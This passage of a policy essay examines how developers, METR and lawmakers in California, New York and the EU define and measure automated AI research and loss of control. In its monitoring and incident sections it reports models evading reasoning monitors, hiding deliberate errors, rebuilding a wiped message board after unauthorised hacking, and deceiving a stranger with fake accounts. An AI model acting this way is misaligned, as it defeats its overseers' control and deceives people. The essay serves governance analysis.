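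The other developers revise their definitions too. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and the first, *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, described its levels as an initial set. OpenAI also plans to revise its framework, so its fivefold threshold may change. A statute that copied any of these texts could soon be out of date, while one that referred to the latest version would let the companies change what the law requires.

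### Who decides whether a model has crossed the line

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the trust. If the company concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, and it has removed important information from the public version of its risk report, it must bring in an outside reviewer. The trust can also request a review earlier. But reviewers can only comment, and unless the trust has requested a review, the company can avoid one by concluding that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

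At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The May essay notes that the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for every tracked category except self-improvement. Outside organisations had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* concludes that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

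The people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would also bear much of the burden if they decided it had. OpenAI's rule is the strictest because the company would have to halt development. It could relax its requirements if a rival released a comparable model without comparable protection, but it would have to say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, but says it cannot commit to following its full recommendations on its own. Google DeepMind would require a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, but only before release or high-risk internal use.

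A legislator could keep most of the wording but give the decision to a regulator. The regulator would then need the company's records of staff, computing power, experiments and successive models, and would have to estimate for itself how fast the company would have progressed without AI.

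## How automated AI research is measured, and what the measurements have shown

By November 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason. Both judgements are uncertain because every method of measuring automated AI research misses something. Benchmarks stopped being useful first. Anthropic then turned to a survey of its staff and later to the trend in its models' scores, and it became less and less sure that its models were below its threshold.

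### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

The most direct way to measure automated AI research is to give a model a research task and score the result. In 2024 METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks, and also gave the tasks to human experts. With two hours per task, the best AI agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents.

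Most of Anthropic's automated tests stopped being informative with Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. In one test, the model has to make a small program run faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equal to 40 hours of human work, and Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up, according to SmarterX, a company that teaches businesses about AI. The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), a newsletter issue on the model, quotes Anthropic's admission that Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", which means it scored too high for the results to rule anything out.

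Tests like these are much better at showing that a model can't replace a researcher than at showing that it can. A model that can't do 40 hours of well-defined engineering certainly can't replace a researcher, but a model that passes may not be able to either. The test supplies a clear goal and an automatic score, and researchers usually have neither. They have to choose a problem, notice when a promising result is wrong, and decide when to give up. Once the best models pass, the evaluator has to build harder tasks or find another kind of evidence.

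### The survey of 16 staff

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's judgement on Opus 4.6 rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 staff members. By Anthropic's count, none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Their estimates of how much the model increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%.

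These numbers are fragile. If only one person answered 700%, excluding that answer would lower the mean to about 115%. Even if all 16 respondents had said the model could not replace a junior colleague, the result would be consistent with about a sixth of a much larger staff believing that it could.

Taken at face value, the median implies that a typical respondent was working twice as fast. If progress grows only with the square root of research labour, that speedup would have left Anthropic well short of doubling its rate of progress.

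In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) objected to the small sample in Anthropic's survey, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

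METR agreed with the conclusion anyway, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research unaided in the most important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. So Anthropic was probably right, but much of the evidence came from three months of public use, and a regulator deciding before release would not have had it.

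### What a controlled trial can add

A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gave it good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers worked on 246 of their real tasks, with AI allowed on some and forbidden on others. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. The participants misjudged even the direction of the effect, and a survey cannot correct for that kind of error. The tools in the trial date from early 2025, so the result does not show that AI slows programmers down today.

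Controlled trials take months, by which time the developer may have a better model. They also require people to work without AI, which researchers who spend their days directing agents might refuse to do or might have become bad at. A trial that times individual tasks cannot easily capture a change in which tasks people attempt. If a team that used to run two experiments a week now runs ten, comparing the time per experiment misses some of the benefit, and may not show whether the additional experiments were worth running.

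### Why AI's share of the work is not its effect on speed

Developers can more easily count what AI produces. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The share of work that Claude leads, 26%, is a better measure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

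Even a perfect measure of AI's share would not show how much faster research is going. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the part's share of the original working time and s is how many times faster that part becomes. If coding takes 40% of the working time in AI research and AI makes it ten times faster, coding then takes 4% of the original time and everything else still takes 60%. The whole job takes 64% as long as before, so it goes only about 1.6 times as fast.

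| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share goes 10 times faster | Whole job, if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| 40% | 1.6 times as fast | 1.7 times as fast |
| 50% | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 90% | 5.3 times as fast | 10 times as fast |

Anthropic has reported that Claude leads 26% of the work and that AI has some part in 90% of it. If each percentage were the share of working time that AI made ten times faster, research would go 1.3 times as fast using the first figure and 5.3 times as fast using the second. The actual speedup is presumably between these, because AI probably helps only a little with much of the 90%.

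Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed mix of work, but people change what they do when part of it takes less time. Researchers who can get a prototype in ten minutes may build one instead of arguing for a week about whether an idea would work, which would make the real speed-up larger than the one calculated from the formula. Spending longer checking code they didn't write would reduce it.

### The bend in Anthropic's trend

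Another approach is to measure how quickly models improve, regardless of how much of the work AI did. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so evaluators can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. If the line through its models' scores gets steeper, progress has sped up.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported gains above the previous trend but attributed them to "factors other than AI-accelerated R&D". Anthropic therefore concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, then defined as the ability to compress two years of progress into one. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and conceded that Mythos Preview had saturated many of its most objective tests.

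The attribution of discoveries to people or AI matters most, and outsiders can't check it. Anthropic is best placed to judge because its researchers know which discoveries went into the model and who made them. But crediting a discovery to whoever had the idea can understate AI's part in it. If Claude fixed hundreds of bugs and halved the time each experiment took, the researcher would still get the credit, even though the idea might have come six months later without Claude.

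Anthropic acknowledged that trends are "highly noisy and backward-looking". Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, about six weeks before the card came out. Any help it gave with research would mostly improve later models, so its own score could not show how much it was speeding up research. A regulator who waited for the trend to change would therefore always be assessing how much the previous generation of models had helped.

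### Just under a factor of two

By the summer, Anthropic's estimates were very close to the threshold, which by then was a doubling of the rate of progress. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered its models as of 15 July, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

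METR saw the private version and calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that the acceleration was 1.97-fold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Nobody can measure the acceleration precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. Anthropic's public wording was defensible as a report of its best guess, but it suggested a margin that the company did not have.

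The most thorough attempt to measure the acceleration came in November. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main results, which compare the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

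| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's index scores, relative to the earlier period | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, under other reasonable methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
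| Part of the acceleration that comes from AI | Perhaps 80% |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent gains look larger than they were, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, and METR was unsure how well gains on well-specified tasks carry over to other kinds of tasks.

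The 80% figure is a guess by people who had seen the evidence. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its earlier level. On these numbers, a law that applied once AI alone had doubled the rate would not yet cover Anthropic, though a law that required a doubling caused mostly by AI would come very close to doing so.

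### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its S-1, the registration document for its stock market listing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra argued the same week, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), that the company had already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

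Cotra's reading is reasonable, though Anthropic's wording leaves room to dispute it. The July policy compares the current rate of progress with the fastest rate the company sustained without much help from AI. METR's baseline was instead the average over a specific 19-month period, which METR acknowledged might have been unusually slow. The policy also requires that AI plausibly account for the faster progress, and METR's guess that AI was behind most of it supports Cotra's reading. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

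Cotra also estimated how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace of progress. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast. If algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, that takes four to nine times as much labour. The easy discoveries then run out sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the pace keeps rising. Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold increase in labour is needed at present. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelvefold.

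The agreement between these two figures is weaker evidence than it seems. METR had criticised staff estimates as evidence in May, and the typical answer in February had been only twofold. Under Amdahl's law, researchers would work ten times as fast only if AI cut the time for 90% of their work to zero or greatly sped up nearly all of it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers saw "signs of life". This doesn't contradict Cotra, because AI can still speed up work that people lead, but it makes tenfold seem high. The calculation is also sensitive to how much labour matters. With an exponent on labour of 0.7 instead of Cotra's 0.5, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take less than four times the labour.

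Readers can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a real concern, since publishing a list of the discoveries that sped up Anthropic's research would presumably speed up everyone else's. But the redactions leave the public relying on the judgement of METR, which was there at Anthropic's invitation.

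Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and that criticising the redactions could affect its future access. A regulator with the legal power to see the records would not risk losing access by criticising a developer. It would still need people with METR's skills, many of whom the developers also want to hire.

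### OpenAI's finding on GPT-6.2 Astra

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol together and determined that only Astra met its "High" threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI defines this threshold by comparing a model's help to that of a good mid-career engineer assisting each researcher. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that Astra was the first model it had deployed externally that met the threshold.

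OpenAI has provided the best evidence so far that a threshold for automated AI research can work. It used one definition to distinguish between two of its own models, and it published the less convenient result without waiting for months of faster progress to confirm it. OpenAI's task was easier than Anthropic's in one respect. Its threshold concerns how much a model helps, so an evaluator can compare two models directly, whereas Anthropic has to compare its actual progress with the progress it would have made without AI.

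Astra's "High" rating for self-improvement had consequences, though it is hard to say how many. OpenAI said it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both Astra and Sol, and had strengthened its internal security against misuse by people and unauthorised behaviour by the models. But Sol had not reached "High" for self-improvement, and OpenAI had also rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical weapons, which would have justified much of the same protection. The self-improvement rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing Astra, because its framework allows release at that level.

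Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for admitting the result "rather than dodging", and thought the extra monitoring and alignment checks had some value but probably wouldn't be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI's own tests partly support that doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

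The finding is more encouraging to a regulator about definitions than about enforcement, because OpenAI had little reason to resist a verdict that let the release go ahead. It might have interpreted the evidence quite differently if "High" had required it to stop.

### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure the same month in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Under the proposal, each company would adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

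Log-perplexity shows how well a model has learned from pretraining, the first stage of training, so it is also called the pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, then averages these values over the whole text. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 90% in one place and 20% in another, the two values would be 0.11 and 1.61, and their average would be 0.86. A lower average is better.

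The OpenAI figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) cover a surprisingly narrow range. The last column converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
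| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Perplexity has advantages for a regulator. It is a single number that developers already calculate, and they have it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, turns the model into a capable agent. It also saturates more slowly than a benchmark and doesn't require estimating what would have happened without AI.

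*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models and found a speed-up that the benchmarks had not shown so clearly. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, which is 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the new rate.

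This does not mean that AI was doing seven times as much research, or that models were becoming useful seven times as fast. Like Anthropic's trend, perplexity does not show causes. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted using only a small amount of text.

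Mowshowitz also raised the possibility that OpenAI had not corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. If the same passage is divided into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well scores 1.00 instead of 0.90. Without a correction, the change would have hidden some of the progress before 2026 and made the later bend look sharper. Uncorrected differences in tokenization would also make comparisons between companies meaningless, though evaluators could avoid the problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens.

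### Anthropic's objections to the limit

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The most damaging objection to a limit on pretraining loss is that loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. OpenAI's own graph supports the objection. Mowshowitz observes that it shows little difference between GPT-4 and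 GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

Developers could also game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost them almost nothing. A regulator might make gaming harder by keeping the test text secret and inspecting the training methods. The regulator would need a new text anyway, because OpenAI's came from its internal code, which it is unlikely to share with competitors.

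Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit meant to slow automated AI research could therefore make loss of control more likely. This worry is serious, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in which stage of training a limit restricts.

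Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, scores on the Epoch index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a limit could cut the speed of progress by at most about half. The real effect would be smaller, because companies would probably also redirect money and staff to the stages the limit didn't cover. Still, halving the speed would roughly cancel the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, and no other proposed measure has been shown to do as much.

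Legislators would still not know where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. OpenAI can report that the mathematical breakthroughs began at about 0.76 only because it has already built that model. A legislator who chose 0.70 would not know which abilities appear at that level. The limit could be justified as a precaution, but it would not identify a particular dangerous ability.

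Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance. A combination of measures would be harder to game than loss alone. But the speed-up from AI is hard to measure. After spending 11 weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure it, METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 times or 3 times.

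## How existing laws and codes describe loss of control

California, New York and the EU all have rules that cover loss of control, but the rules describe the hazard in general terms and leave each company to write its own threshold. None sets a threshold that an outsider could test. The rules mention automated AI research much less, usually as a possible cause of some other danger.

### A route to mass harm

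California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Most of those duties depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk". In the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things in that incident:

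- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Loss of control therefore counts only as a possible cause of a certain amount of harm. A model that copied itself to a stranger's server and sat idle would not qualify unless someone could foresee it contributing to deaths or losses on that scale. The precise figures would help a court after a disaster, but "foreseeable and material" gives anyone estimating the risk beforehand little guidance on how likely the harm must be.

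The item on unsupervised crime covers more than weapons. An AI agent that stole enough money from bank accounts would fall under it, whether a person had told it to steal or it had started on its own, as long as nobody was meaningfully supervising it. This is sensible drafting, because investigators may struggle to establish whether a person directed the theft, and the victims lose the same money either way.

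The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies the definition almost word for word. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Both laws use the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. California's opening findings give some indication of its meaning by listing loss of control, alongside hacking and biological attacks, as an example of the risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions". New York's version of that sentence omits the examples, so a judge there would have even less guidance on what the phrase means.

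### What developers have to report

The phrase appears in the laws' operative rules on "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to a state office. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
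- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

One injured person is enough to trigger the loss-of-control item, whereas a catastrophic risk requires more than 50. Only the deception item can apply before anyone is harmed. It is also the closest either law comes to a test of propensity, since it depends on what a model has done. It doesn't apply to deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, which is reasonable, because developers would otherwise have to report their own successful safety tests.

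The Hugging Face breach shows how narrow the item is. The breach apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company. They rebuilt a message board after OpenAI had wiped it, which was defiant but may not have been deceptive. The exception for deception tests probably would not have applied, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. But someone would still have had to show that the episode materially increased the risk of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI could plausibly argue that it had nothing to report.

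Claude Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test fits even less well, because it used fake accounts to deceive a stranger and the item covers only deception of the developer. Two of the clearest cases in 2026 of models acting without permission might therefore fall outside both states' reporting rules.

California and New York differ more in their reporting deadlines than in their definitions. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, while New York gives them 72 hours. New York's 72 hours can also start once the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. If an incident like the Hugging Face breach were reportable, New York could argue that the 72 hours began in May, when OpenAI's engineers first noticed unauthorised traffic.

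### How the state laws use developers' own thresholds

Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but neither lets an official block a model's release because the model is too dangerous. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but legislators did not mention propensity.

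In California and New York, the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while in New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. This usefully turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because a company that promises to halt at a particular test score is much easier to sue than one that promises to exercise holistic judgement. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

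New York requires slightly more than California. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California requires them only to describe how they approach it. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers owners, addresses and contacts, not what the model can do.

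### Automated AI research inside the company

Neither state's law lists automated AI research as a hazard, but both cover it indirectly through duties on internal deployment. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. In California, the developer can specify a different reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to it.

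These summaries matter because the laws' other disclosures are due when a developer releases a model to outsiders. Giving a model to one's own staff doesn't count as deploying it, so a company could use a model for a year to design its successors without publishing a transparency report on it. The quarterly summaries would then be the state's main regular source of information about the model. They are exempt from public-records laws, so a developer could include evidence on research speed that it would redact from a public report.

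However, the laws don't require that evidence. A developer has to assess internal use only for catastrophic risk, which must involve weapons, unsupervised crime or evasion of control. If a company's models tripled the pace of its research while its staff still appeared to control them, the company could conclude that the speed-up created no catastrophic risk and leave it out of the summary. The duty would work better if legislators also required developers to report how much of their research AI performs, whether or not they thought it dangerous.

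### Loss of control as a topic in the EU

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they are meeting the AI Act's mandatory duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers following the code must always assess four "specified" risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says the code lists these four in an appendix, separately from the wider types of risk that developers must also consider.

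Developers therefore cannot skip loss of control. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines it as risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Unlike the Californian definition, this one has no minimum number of casualties. It is also easier to meet than the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer that could shut a model down but couldn't reliably direct it would still face a loss-of-control risk under the code.

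The code lists automated AI research as a source of loss of control. The hazard may emerge from self-replication, self-improvement, power-seeking and the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models, among other things. The code also includes the ability to automate AI research in a separate list of capabilities to consider when identifying risks. A developer could therefore decide that automated research is a systemic risk in its own right, but nothing obliges it to. If its staff could still direct, modify and shut down every model, the developer could argue that even very fast research posed no risk of loss of control.

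The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* covers what makes a model dangerous better than the state laws do. Under the code, developers are to consider a model's propensities and affordances (the opportunities its surroundings give it) as well as its capabilities. However, developers can leave propensities out when they set their risk tiers.

The code requires developers to set their own measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also calls for state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out the risk, so a company can't easily rely on a weak test.

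Developers must send a report on the model's risks to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They then have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The *Safety and Security Chapter* counts a model's self-exfiltration as such a breach. Self-exfiltration would apparently be reportable in Europe even if nobody had been hurt, while the matching item in California requires a death or injury.

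### What OpenAI wrote when it had to

OpenAI published its response to these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and that the new document applied parts of it to specific legal duties. Because of these laws, the new framework also sets three tiers for loss of control, an area in which the older framework's only tracked category was self-improvement.

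The definition combines the European and American texts. It starts with the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, then adds evasion of control and autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. The document also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Each tier covers both a model's skill and its stealth. In tier 1, a model can complete complex tasks, but not as well as experts, and it deceives people only in narrow scenarios that strongly prompt it to. In tier 2, its work is broadly equivalent to an expert's, and it can "reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods", including monitoring of its written reasoning. In tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading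 human control.

The same document's other tiers are noticeably more concrete.

| What the upper two tiers specify | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses the model | A novice with basic technical training, then an expert or nobody | A small organisation, then nobody | Not stated |
| What the model achieves | Help with a known threat, then a highly dangerous new threat or a full production cycle | Automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, then on hardened ones | Expert-level work with reliable evasion, then better work with evasion that monitoring may miss |
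| Comparison | The tools available in 2021, for the novice | None | Human experts |
| Direct sign of success | A working biological or chemical agent | A working exploit or a completed attack | A failure to detect evasion |

The chemical and biological tiers are the most precise. They specify whom to recruit for a test, what those people should attempt and what tools to compare the model with. Evaluators can't let novices make a real pathogen, so they must use substitutes, but they know what the substitutes stand for. The cyber tiers are vaguer, but evaluators can check whether an exploit works.

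The test for tier 3 of loss of control is more unusual, because the sign of danger is that monitoring has stopped working. An evaluator can partly address this problem by telling a model to misbehave secretly and counting how often a monitor catches it. This shows whether the model can hide its misbehavior, but if a model hides it without being told to, the evaluator has nothing to check the monitor's verdict against. The result also depends on how good the monitor is. If OpenAI built a better one, an unchanged model could drop out of tier 3. That might fairly reflect the lower risk, but the test would no longer measure what the model can do.

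The wording leaves room for interpretation, as OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show. Astra can hide deliberate errors from a monitor when told to, which looks like the evasion described in tier 2. But a single experiment may not amount to "a variety of evaluation methods", and the document doesn't specify how many methods or what detection rate would qualify. It also doesn't explain how to classify a model that is excellent at engineering but easy to monitor, or one that is mediocre at engineering but good at evading monitors. The highest tiers for cyber and for biological weapons avoid this problem by joining their conditions with "or".

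The loss-of-control tiers also leave out how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI says they take account of the potential for "unsanctioned or unauthorized action", but each tier describes only what a model can do. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra behaved very differently in the test that OpenAI built after the breach, but that difference would not change either model's tier.

Automated AI research has nearly disappeared from the tiers. OpenAI lists self-improvement twice in one sentence about the sources of loss of control, but omits the code's reference to self-replication. It calls the tiers "exploratory" except where they concern self-improvement. Yet none of the tiers measures the speed of research, so they have no equivalent of the fivefold acceleration in the Preparedness Framework. A regulator relying only on the legal document could compare a model with human experts but would have no threshold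 for the speed of the company's research.

Exploratory tiers with no numbers seem unlikely to satisfy a code that asks for measurable ones. In OpenAI's defence, no other developer has published an obviously better set, and OpenAI was candid that its tiers are exploratory. It also did more for loss of control than for harmful manipulation, for which it set no tiers. The highest cyber tier in the May document, Tier 3, matches the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" threshold, and OpenAI said in September that Astra had met that threshold. The code requires a tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would presumably have to write a fourth cyber tier.

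The document applies only to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so the document would have covered it only as one of those internal cases.

### Two federal definitions

The US government had already tried to define evasion of control as a capability. President Biden's October 2023 order, archived in AGORA as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such tasks were helping non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and permitting "evasion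 of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation.

The definition sensibly included models that someone could easily modify to gain a dangerous ability, and developers could not escape it by adding safeguards for customers. It did not mention automated AI research. Officials did not have to decide whether a model could evade control before asking for information, because until the Commerce Department set more detailed conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, security and test results, including any tests for self-replication. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

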